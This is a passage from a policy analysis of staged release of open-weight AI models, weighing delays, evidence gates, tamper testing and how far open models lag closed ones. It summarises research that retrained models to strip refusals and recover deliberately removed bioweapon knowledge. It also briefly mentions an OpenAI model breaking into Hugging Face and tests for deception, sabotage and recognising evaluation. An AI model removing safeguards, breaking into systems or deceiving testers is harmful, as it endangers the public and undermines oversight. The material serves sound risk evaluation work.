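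The best head start in the game for software with two flaws is 24 weeks, which reduces the frequency of attacks by about a fifth. With one flaw, the best head start is only 12 weeks, and real products can have hundreds of flaws. Landolt and colleagues had to choose the cost of delay themselves, and they got the weekly success rates by asking GPT-5.1 to play a panel of five security experts. They present their result as support for a head start, not as a precise duration. A head start of some length was best in 80% to 95% of their simulations with one flaw.

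In their game, attackers cannot get a comparable model elsewhere during the head start. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* drops this assumption. A head start succeeds only if defenders finish before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish their work, λ the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ the length of the head start in years. If the two times are independent and each rate is constant, the chance of success is

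P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The paper's baseline value for λ is 0.95, which means that attackers take just over a year on average. If defenders take three months on average (μ = 4), a six-month head start succeeds 74% of the time, and an unlimited one only 81%. If defenders take six months on average, a six-month head start succeeds 52% of the time, which is less than the 57% that the faster defenders achieve with a three-month head start. Funding repairs may therefore achieve more than lengthening the delay. However, the baseline is an assumption, and faster attackers would lower all these figures.

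*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides data on a real head start by comparing large US firms in Glasswing with Chinese technology firms, which never had access to Mythos. The Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure also fell, by 0.9 percentage points from 1.4%. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, so much of that fall reflects the larger number of disclosures. The result is good evidence that large firms can use a head start productively and that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that successful attacks became rarer. The study is also limited because Anthropic chose the Glasswing firms, the Chinese firms follow different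 disclosure rules, and Mosk could not observe whether users installed the repairs.

### A fixed delay with invented numbers

A simple example shows how to weigh a delay against its cost. Suppose that publishing a dangerous model's weights immediately would cause harm of 100, and that the harm shrinks as defenders make repairs. After a wait of T months, it is

100e^(−0.3T).

Each month of delay costs 5 in lost benefits. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another month prevents more harm than it costs. The harm falls at a rate of 30e^(−0.3T) a month, so the best wait satisfies

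30e^(−0.3T) = 5, which gives T = ln(6)/0.3 ≈ 6 months.

By then the remaining harm is about 17 and the loss from delay is 30. The total, about 47, is less than half the harm from immediate release.

Now suppose another developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model at month 4. Waiting is still worthwhile until then, because it prevents about 9 in harm a month. After that, anyone who wants to do harm can use the other model, so keeping to the original six months would cost another 10 without preventing any more harm.

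The best wait also depends, less obviously, on the speed of repairs. If the rate of decline is 1 instead of 0.3, defenders work so fast that three months is enough. At 0.1, the best wait is about seven months. At 0.05, repairs are so slow that no delay is worthwhile. This fits Gans's finding that better search tools can strengthen the case for staging without requiring a longer head start.

### When most models are safe

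The example so far assumes that everyone knows the model is dangerous. Suppose instead that only 10% of the models a law covers are dangerous, and that publishing the others causes no harm. A six-month delay for all of them still costs 30 per model, but it prevents only about 8 in harm on average. A shorter delay would also cost more than the harm it prevents, since even the first month would cost 5 and prevent only about 2.6.

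A test can limit the delay to models that seem dangerous. Suppose 10 out of 100 models are dangerous, and the test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It then flags 8 dangerous models and 9 safe ones, and only those 17 have to wait.

| Rule | Harm prevented per model | Cost of delay per model | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Six-month delay for every model | 8.3 | 30.0 | −21.7 |
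| Test that catches 80%, six-month hold | 6.7 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| Test that catches 50%, six-month hold | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Test that catches 80%, 3.5-month hold | 5.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The test turns a large loss into a small gain, but the gain disappears at 50% detection. These figures also leave out the cost of testing. Delaying every model by about two weeks to wait for results would cancel the gain from the better test. An agency should therefore run the tests while people can already use the model through an API, because they then lose less by waiting for the weights.

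The last row of the table shows that six months is too long to hold flagged models. More than half of them are safe, so the hold should be shorter than for a model known to be dangerous. A more accurate test would justify a longer hold.

Fixed delays become more attractive when a larger share of the models a law covers is dangerous. With these numbers, some delay is worthwhile if more than a sixth of covered models are dangerous, and a six-month delay for all of them is better than using the better test if more than about 72% are. The share could be that high under a law that covers only models with specified dangerous abilities, but measuring those abilities first would be a kind of test.

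Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, give a more general argument for a gate. Developers in their model tend to be more optimistic than the public about the harm their products will do. Even if they must pay for actual damage, optimistic developers still release somewhat too readily because they expect to pay little. A tax on expected damage could correct this only if the regulator knew what the developer believed, but a developer could feign pessimism to pay less.

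The best policy in their model has two steps. If uncertainty about the harm is low, the regulator allows immediate release. Otherwise it orders a limited trial and then uses the results to approve the product or withdraw it. The chance that a trial with m users reveals the risk is

(m/κ)^α,

where κ is the number of users needed to be certain of learning it and α measures how quickly more users help. If κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5, a trial with 2,500 users has a 50% chance of revealing the risk. The earliest users teach the regulator most, so a limited stage can provide much of the evidence.

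Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the regulator can reverse an early release. That is roughly true of hosted access but not of gated download, so a staging law could apply their policy only if the developer kept the weights on its own servers during the trial stage. They also cite two models that show why economists disagree about delay. In one, waiting is better because uncertainty about disasters resolves over time, while in the other, faster adoption is better, as long as it can be reversed, because people learn by using a technology.

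*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) concludes that a regulator should pair a fixed tax with a hard limit on use, and change the limit only as its view of the technology's safety changes. A fixed delay breaks this rule unless the regulator learns something about safety during the delay. Sometimes it does, because a dangerous model might cause a visible incident while it is on a hosted service.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model has a 20% chance of causing such an incident each month. After six months without one, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 3%. But if the provider's filters reduce the monthly chance of an incident to 2%, the chance that the model is dangerous falls only to 9% after six months.

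### What fixed delays do better

A fixed delay has practical advantages that these calculations leave out. Developers can plan around a known date, and defenders know how long they have. The agency needs no laboratory to enforce the delay, and a developer cannot shorten it by training a model to do well on a test. A delay also works for dangers that nobody can test reliably. In the example, the test gained nothing at 50% detection, and the agency would still have had to pay for it.

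A developer could still start the delay early by opening an expensive hosted service that hardly anyone uses. The law should start the delay only when a minimum number of defenders have working access.

The main danger of an evidence gate is that it may never open. In the example, holding the flagged models causes an average loss of 0.85 a month for every model the law covers. After about nine and a half months, the total loss exceeds 8, all the harm the flagged dangerous models could have done. If an agency kept every flagged model private permanently, the law would do more harm than good.

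Capable open-weight models are the most exposed to this, because their safeguards do not last. The agency also has an incentive to be too cautious. If it approves a model that later shuts down a hospital, people will blame the agency, but few will notice the benefits lost when a model is never released.

### Combining a clock with a test

A law could combine a fixed delay and an evidence gate by setting a minimum wait for every covered model and a deadline for the regulator's decision. It would also specify what happens if the regulator misses the deadline.

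The minimum wait should be about as long as the tests take, so that testing adds no further delay. The US order of June 2026 instead set a maximum of 30 days for government access and no minimum. The deadline protects developers from an agency that never answers, but it should pause until the developer hands over the required evidence. Otherwise, a developer could withhold it and wait for automatic approval.

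Whether the default is release or refusal matters most when an agency has too few staff to decide on time. The public bears the risk of an unfinished review if the model is released by default, while the developer and its users bear it if the model is refused. The choice of default should depend on what the agency already knows.

After a two-month deadline, waiting another month would cost 5. It would prevent about 14 in harm if the model is dangerous, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above about 35%. A model that the better test flags has a 47% chance of being dangerous, and one that passes has about a 2% chance. The law should hold the flagged model by default and allow the other to be released.

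Even for a flagged model, waiting in the example stops being worthwhile after about three and a half months in total, unless the agency finds new evidence of danger. But if publishing a dangerous model immediately would cause harm of 1,000 instead of 100, the extra month is worthwhile at a 3.5% chance of danger. Default refusal is therefore easier to justify for a model that might help someone cause mass deaths than for one that might make fraud cheaper.

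The 90-day convention for disclosing software flaws, which can be extended by 30 days, is already a form of default release. Landolt and colleagues trace the reasoning to an earlier model in which the best deadline gives the vendor enough time to write a fix but still pressures it to act.

The comparison with disclosing software flaws supports setting deadlines more than it supports automatically publishing weights. The threat of disclosure puts pressure on the company that can fix the flaw. Automatically releasing a model would put pressure on the regulator, but the public would suffer the harm. A released model can also endanger more products than a published flaw does, because it can find flaws in many of them. If a rule releases untested models by default, the agency should therefore have enough funding to meet nearly all its deadlines.

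### Small models on a timetable

A related proposal uses a fixed delay to make closed developers more open. In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), who work at the AI company Martian, call for a law requiring any developer of a frontier model to also publish a small "analog" of it, with between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters. The developer would train the analog on the same data, teach it to imitate the larger model, and publish its weights within one to three months of deploying the original.

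Outside researchers could then study an analog of a closed model without waiting for the developer's permission. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000 in computing and hosting, or around 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. If a developer failed to publish one, regulators could fine it or suspend its future releases. A staging law could borrow the idea by letting researchers download an analog while the full model's weights stay private.

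The proposal depends on safety findings carrying over from the small model to the large one. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers found a way to suppress a planted harmful behaviour in a model with 500 million parameters. When they transferred the method to a model with 3 billion, the behaviour's trigger, which had almost always worked, worked less than 5% of the time. This is encouraging, but the larger model was only six times the size of the smaller one, while a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. An analog also cannot reveal an ability that appears only in the larger model, as with the small versions of GPT-2.

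The paper's case for safety is also in some tension with its own evidence. Upadhyay and colleagues expect analogs to be too weak for serious misuse, but they cite evidence that developers can compress very large models with less than 2% loss of ability. An analog with 5% of the parameters of a trillion-parameter model would still be large, at 50 billion. They would require a security evaluation before publication but do not specify what happens if an analog fails it and the three-month deadline passes. A law would need to let the regulator extend the deadline in that case or accept a smaller analog.

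### Delay for defenders

Any delay in publishing weights also holds back defenders who need them. Brian Williamson, a consultant whose clients include technology companies, makes this objection in an opinion piece for CEPA, a policy think tank. His example is the break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI model. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It then succeeded with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. Williamson argues that restrictions will at best delay determined hackers and may leave defenders at a disadvantage.

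In *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz also considers speed essential. He warns that the costs of AI in cybersecurity may favour attackers, and he wants organisations to adopt frontier models quickly to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

The objection is strongest where skilled attackers can find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders. Under the baseline values in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 38% of sophisticated attackers and 30% of defenders would have a substitute within six months. Immediate release would therefore help a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers, but it would also give the model to opportunistic attackers, most of whom could not otherwise get one. Each of the paper's four policies, from controlled access to immediate open release, is best under some assumptions, so the objection does not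 rule out delay in general.

Giving a few firms early access can also affect everyone else. Mosk found that outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. This gave companies without access some extra help, though people using public tools are a poor substitute for Mythos.

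The Hugging Face case is a stronger argument against strict filters than against delaying the release of weights. GLM-5.2 was already public, so a staging duty for new models would not have removed it. A hosted model without the filters could probably have done the same work if Hugging Face had already had permission to use it. A staging law should therefore let defenders register in advance, because a company under attack cannot wait weeks for an agency or developer to approve its application.

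## What tests can show before weights are released

People who download a model's weights can remove its safeguards. A developer that wants to move from API access to open weights therefore needs evidence about the model without those safeguards, a version its customers have never used.

Hosted access can provide part of that evidence by showing what people try to do with the model and how fast defenders respond. Hosted fine-tuning could show more, but commercial providers screen out harmful training data. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer using hosted fine-tuning as a step towards open weights would usually leave the data unrestricted, so that it could observe realistic misuse. A staging law could let approved testers use unrestricted data and keep the screening for everyone else.

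### Why refusals are weak evidence

OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave it a set of questions about creating biological threats, and it scored zero because it refused to answer. A copy that OpenAI had retrained to stop refusing and to do better at biology beat the experts' score of about 20%. Someone testing the original through an API would have seen only the refusals and not learned how much the model knew.

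Training a model to forget dangerous knowledge works little better than training it to refuse. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 and tested eight methods of removing biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that altered the model itself.

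The original model answered 70% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The most successful removal method cut that to 26%, about the same as guessing. The best prompts raised the score only to 28%, so a tester with API access would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Altering the model raised the score to 66%.

Retraining took at most 16 rounds of weight adjustments to undo the effects of each method that had left the model useful. One other method mostly withstood retraining, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model struggled to write fluently.

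Later defences have lasted longer, though not as long as their developers often report. Casper and colleagues found that developers often report resistance to thousands of harmful training examples. When other teams attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted several hundred rounds of retraining. A regulator should therefore give little weight to a safeguard that only its developer has attacked.

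Simulated tampering shows only what the testers managed to extract, and other attackers may extract more, so it does not give the tighter upper bound that Tse and colleagues say it does. But retraining a model usually reveals more than prompting it. In experiments by Che and colleagues, retraining did at least as well as the best prompt-based attack on 64 of 65 models, and at least as well as private attacks devised by the UK's AI Security Institute on 60 of them. All the models were versions of one small model, so the exact proportions may not hold for larger ones.

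Refusals affect hacking tests less, because many models hardly ever refuse. Gpt-oss refused none of OpenAI's hacking tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when the UK institute and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined Moonshot's Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or carrying out attacks. An ordinary API test already measures much of the danger of a model like that.

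### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company asked two questions before publication. The first, about absolute risk, was whether attackers could retrain the model until it reached "High" ability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The second, about marginal risk, was whether publishing the model would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. A staging law would need to cover both kinds of risk.

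Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They took the attacker's role themselves, using OpenAI's own training methods. They removed the model's refusals almost completely without reducing its general ability, then trained one version on biology with access to the web and another on 264 practice challenges from hacking competitions.

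The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the "High" level, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, where it led by one point. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model with web access.

Training the model on hacking made little difference. Its scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Both it and o3 failed every attack on a simulated network unless they had hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching published code for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live network.

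OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that neither version reached "High". The study is good evidence for that conclusion, since few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. It is weaker as a measure of the worst case, which it could understate because the training data covered only some of the relevant skills and the model had fairly basic tools. The comparison with other open-weight models made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it should have, because OpenAI did not retrain those models and so underestimated what people could already do with them.

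The hacking results no longer describe what open-weight models can do. In the 2026 government tests, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Its attacks reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, which the agencies had rated the best open-weight model at hacking as of June, and 28.5 for the leading US models. The agencies judged Kimi K3 "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone directed it and gave it a way in. A regulator can keep using OpenAI's method but would have to repeat the test for each new model.

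Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of retraining test before release. Thinking Machines has since reported one for its model Inkling. Many developers could not afford to imitate an attacker with millions of dollars, so a law that required the test should let them use a shared government team.

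### Whether removing dangerous training data lasts

A more durable approach may be to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They used a keyword search to flag suspicious documents, and in one version they then used a small AI classifier to select which of those to remove. The strictest filter discarded about 8% of the documents. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

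The filtered models showed much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and scored as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. O'Brien and colleagues then retrained them on the missing material for 10,000 rounds, using about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models whose safeguards had been added at the end of training.

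That is a large improvement but still a modest barrier, since the whole retraining attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. Finding the right material may be a greater obstacle, because even the relatively harmless research data and tests used in such studies cost more than $200,000 to produce. An attacker could also supply the missing information directly, for example through a search tool. The filtered models answered well when given a document that contained the answer. An extra safeguard blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied documents.

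The tests were also limited. They used multiple-choice questions, and a model could score 46% on the original set just by choosing the longest answer. The researchers removed many questions that models could guess, but the remaining ones still tested knowledge of biology rather than the ability to make a weapon.

Later results are mixed. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work for entire scientific fields but seems less effective for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as abusive language. OpenAI cut several sources of biology data for gpt-oss by about half, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without those cuts. Hacking may be especially hard to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

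Kimi K3.1 Pro gives some idea of how hard it is to remove hacking skills by filtering training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that removing cyberattack material from training reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its failure rate doubled, but it still succeeded about four times in five. Kimi K3 had scored 33%, so the filter removed only about a sixth of the 57.5 points the new model would otherwise have gained.

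The reduction may not last either. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If Moonshot filtered only that later training, the model still has whatever Kimi K3 learned about hacking from its original data. The durable results in *Deep Ignorance* came from models whose original training data had been filtered.

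Maier also notes that nobody outside Moonshot could check the figures until the weights came out. An evidence gate would need outside testers to check the figures before release and measure how much retraining it takes to recover the missing 9.5 points. If an afternoon of retraining is enough, the filter should count for almost nothing in the decision to publish.

### From test scores to a real laboratory

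A model can answer questions about laboratory work without being much help in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in an eight-week trial with 153 novices, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

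Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

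The trial is weak evidence of safety because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%.

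The participants could probably have gotten more out of the models. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although the models could have commented on photographs of their work. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. An experienced biologist might ask better questions and notice wrong answers. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

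The models ran without their usual safety filters, which makes the trial more relevant to open weights than an ordinary API test. But nobody had retrained them for the task, and they are now more than a year old. Errors in analysing genetic sequences were one of the main weaknesses Hong and colleagues saw, and they mention newer biology systems that make fewer of these errors. The trial therefore cannot show that a current model is safe to publish.

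Trials like this are also too slow to run for every release. OpenAI released GPT-5 six weeks into the eight-week trial, and the results appeared six months after the laboratory work ended. A regulator could instead run one large trial every year or two and use it to check whether the cheaper tests predict what people can really do.

### Inkling and the marginal-risk test

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond alternatives such as closed models and other technologies. This approach is sensible for a single decision, and the release of Inkling in July 2026 shows how a developer can apply it.

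Thinking Machines first ran its own tests on Inkling and a smaller version of the model. The tests covered weapons and hacking, misuse of the models' tools, and harmful requests in 17 languages, with text, images and sound. The results were similar to those for other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how the model treated vulnerable users, including children. FAR.AI tested whether it would help with weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might deceive people, sabotage work or recognise when someone was testing it. None found abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk, or safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of other open-weight models.

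Versions of both models retrained to comply with harmful requests still performed about as well as existing open-weight models on the weapons and hacking tests. Thinking Machines also reasoned that defenders already had to cope with models at least as capable.

This was a reasonable case for a model behind the leaders. Besides comparing scores, the company considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. Wallace and colleagues admit that they left such factors out. Many more criminals will be able to use a model that runs on an ordinary laptop than one with the same hacking score that needs more powerful hardware.

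The result of a marginal-risk test depends heavily on the baseline. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 9.5 points less capable at hacking than its unfiltered version, but 48 points more capable than Kimi K3, which anyone could already download. Moonshot's filter made the release less dangerous, but a regulator would need to know how much danger the release still added.

Closed models are a poor baseline for deciding whether to publish weights. People can sometimes get dangerous help from a hosted model by evading its safeguards, which affects current risk, but the provider can fix the weakness, ban the user or withdraw the model. A regulator that assumed this help would always be available would allow a developer to make a temporary risk permanent by publishing weights.

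### When small steps add up

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk, which Wallace and colleagues raised themselves, is that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level of risk without any single release making a clear difference. CAISI's test results for successive open-weight models illustrate the problem. The scores below are for CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit real flaws in web applications.

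| Model | Release | Score | Gain over the best earlier model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 26.7 | – |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 36.0 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | 42.2 | 6.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 50.5 | 8.3 |

If a law had allowed any release that raised the best score by less than 10 points, all three later models would have passed. Together they raised it by 23.8 points, almost doubling it in less than a year.

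Whether a model can be released also depends on which test is used. On Cybench, another hacking test, R1-0528 gained 18.8 points over R1, and gpt-oss gained another 14. The same 10-point limit would have blocked the release of both. R1 would then have been the only one of the four models still public, and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 23.3 points more than R1, so the limit would have blocked it too. A regulator should therefore use several tests for each danger and base its decision on the largest gain. Otherwise, developers will choose the test on which their model gained least.

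Defenders of marginal risk can rightly reply that each developer is responsible only for its own release. Withholding Kimi K2 Thinking would not have removed gpt-oss from anyone's computer. But a regulator makes a rule for the whole series of releases and can foresee their cumulative effect. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different release threshold.

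A regulator could limit cumulative increases in capability by keeping a second baseline that does not move. If it had fixed DeepSeek R1 as that baseline and set a limit of 20 points above it on CVE-Bench, gpt-oss would have passed at 15.5 points above R1, and Kimi K2 Thinking would have failed at 23.8.

If the regulator refused every model that crossed the limit, developers would rush to publish before others used up the allowance, and later developers would be refused because of earlier releases. Instead, once a model crosses the limit, the regulator should examine it and every later model more closely, asking how much harm a model of that ability could do and whether defences have improved enough to cope with it.

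### A draft evidence standard

The standard below would apply to models that a staging law already covers because of a dangerous ability. A developer would have to meet it separately for each kind of harm before publishing the weights.

| Part | Draft rule | Support from current tests |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Independent testers remove the safeguards, retrain the model for the harmful task, give it search and other tools, and report its best result | Good for hacking; partial for biology, where most tests measure knowledge |
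| Baseline | The best model that anyone can download, after the same retraining, and a second reference fixed for several years | Good, if someone pays to retrain the baseline models |
| Safety margin | The measured gain, its statistical error and an allowance for missed abilities must together stay within a published limit | Good for statistical error; the allowance needs judgement |
| Burden of proof | The developer supplies the results, and the agency must show that they fail the rule | Workable for hacking; weak for biology |
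| Readiness of defences | Defenders have repaired an agreed share of the serious flaws found, and a repeat test confirms it | Partial; repairs are easier to count than installations |
| Reversal | New evidence reopens an approval at any time before publication | Good before publication; nothing can restore control afterwards |

*Safety margin.* Developers that follow the EU's Code already add a margin to risk tiers they design themselves, but here the agency would set the limit. Let *d* be the new model's gain over the baseline, *s* the standard error of that gain, *a* the allowance for abilities the testers missed, and *L* the limit. The model passes if

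d + 1.96s + a ≤ L.

The allowance could come from how much the score rises when testers try additional methods. In OpenAI's hacking tests of gpt-oss, no extra method added more than four points. Suppose the agency adopts four points as the allowance and 10 as the limit, and applies the rule to Rowan, the imaginary software model from earlier. On 1,000 practice networks, Rowan succeeded 46% of the time and the best public model 42%. Its total is

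4 + 4.3 + 4 = 12.3,

so Rowan fails, although it would have passed without the allowance. Its developer could test it on more networks, but it would need about 5,000 to get the total below 10. Hiring better testers could be cheaper, because the agency could then justify a smaller allowance.

Whether a model passes can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the rule forbids publishing a model that makes success in the laboratory more than twice as likely. If the agency has to prove that a model exceeds this limit, the models in the laboratory trial pass, because the best estimate was only 1.4. If the developer has to prove that its model stays below the limit, the same models fail, because the range around that estimate extends to 2.62.

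*Beyond the Binary* argues that a model's weights should be released only if there is credible evidence that developers can mitigate its risks, and that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. This is the right approach for harms that could kill large numbers of people, but US law may require the government to justify refusing a release. A statute could accommodate both by providing that a model fails a test if the range of uncertainty around its result extends past the permitted limit. The agency would still have to prove that the model had failed, but imprecision in the test would count against the developer.

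For biology, that rule could keep a safe model private for years, because few developers could afford a large enough trial. The agency should therefore have to renew the restriction at fixed intervals, using fresh evidence. For hacking, a developer can run thousands of attempts cheaply, so it is reasonable to expect a precise result. For fraud and other lesser harms, holding back a safe model is a relatively more serious mistake, so an inconclusive result should not prevent publication.

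Both Tse and colleagues and Thinking Machines want release to depend partly on how ready defences are, but neither says how to measure this. For hacking, the agency could list the serious flaws that a model finds during its hosted stage and require that, say, 80% of them be repaired before the weights are released. In late May, the repair rate for open-source software during Glasswing was far below that level.

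Counting repairs would not show how many users install them. The agency should therefore also have the retrained model try to break into the systems of a sample of organisations, with their permission, at the start and end of the hosted stage. If it breaks into 40% of them at the start and 35% at the end, the defences are not ready, however many repairs have been made. For biology, the agency could check how many suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders, which is one important defence, but nobody could safely test the whole chain from a model's advice to an outbreak.

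An approval should lapse after perhaps 60 days, so that a developer cannot rely on old tests. The agency should reopen it sooner if someone discovers a better way to draw out the model's abilities, if the developer changes the model, or if a promised defence fails. A refusal should also be open to review if defences improve or someone else publishes an equally capable model.

Once a model's weights are published, Tse and colleagues can offer only measures outside the model, such as action by the websites that host models and better defences for possible victims. A mistaken release also raises the first baseline, so the next dangerous model looks like a smaller step. The fixed reference would limit this effect, because the regulator would measure the next model from the same starting point as before.

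## How fast open models catch up, and release from other countries

No national regulator controls everything its citizens can download, and the strongest open-weight models now come from China. If one country makes its own developers delay a release, the delay protects people only until someone in another country publishes a comparable model.

### How researchers measure the lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the capability lag of an open-weight model as the number of days between the release of its weights and the earlier release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model on this index was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the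 best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

These figures change daily. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day each day because nobody published a stronger open model. Measuring the lag only on release days therefore makes open models look closer than they usually are. If each new leading open model came out 64 days behind and stayed in the lead for 100 days, the average lag would be 64 + 100/2 = 114 days.

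Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of general ability, found that open models lagged by an average of four months from January to May 2026. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, so the lag in general ability may have grown slightly.

A staged-release law aimed at hacking needs a measure of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking specifically. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July 2026 that Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. AISI also tested longer attacks on simulated networks, including a company network of about 20 machines where a full attack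 has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind at hacking, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. It trusts its result on networks less than its result on short tasks because it had fewer networks to test on. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch's hacking index. The lag has probably shrunk since 2025, but these two estimates don't show that it is still shrinking.

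### Why the estimates differ

GLM-5.2 shows how much the estimated lag of open models depends on the choice of test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives separate estimates for hacking and for overall ability, and yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different general index, from Artificial Analysis.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with similar results | Approximate lag |
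|---|---|---|
| General index, used by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Hacking tests, CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall ability, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attacks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

A test hides how far open models lag when it is easy enough for both open and closed models to answer nearly every question. CAISI scored the open model GLM-5.2 at 91.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 92.9%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. An index that gives a lot of weight to easy tests will make open models look closer than they are on harder ones.

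Public tests can also overstate a model's ability, because developers may train on the questions, even by accident. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on a public test of fixing software, compared with 87.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

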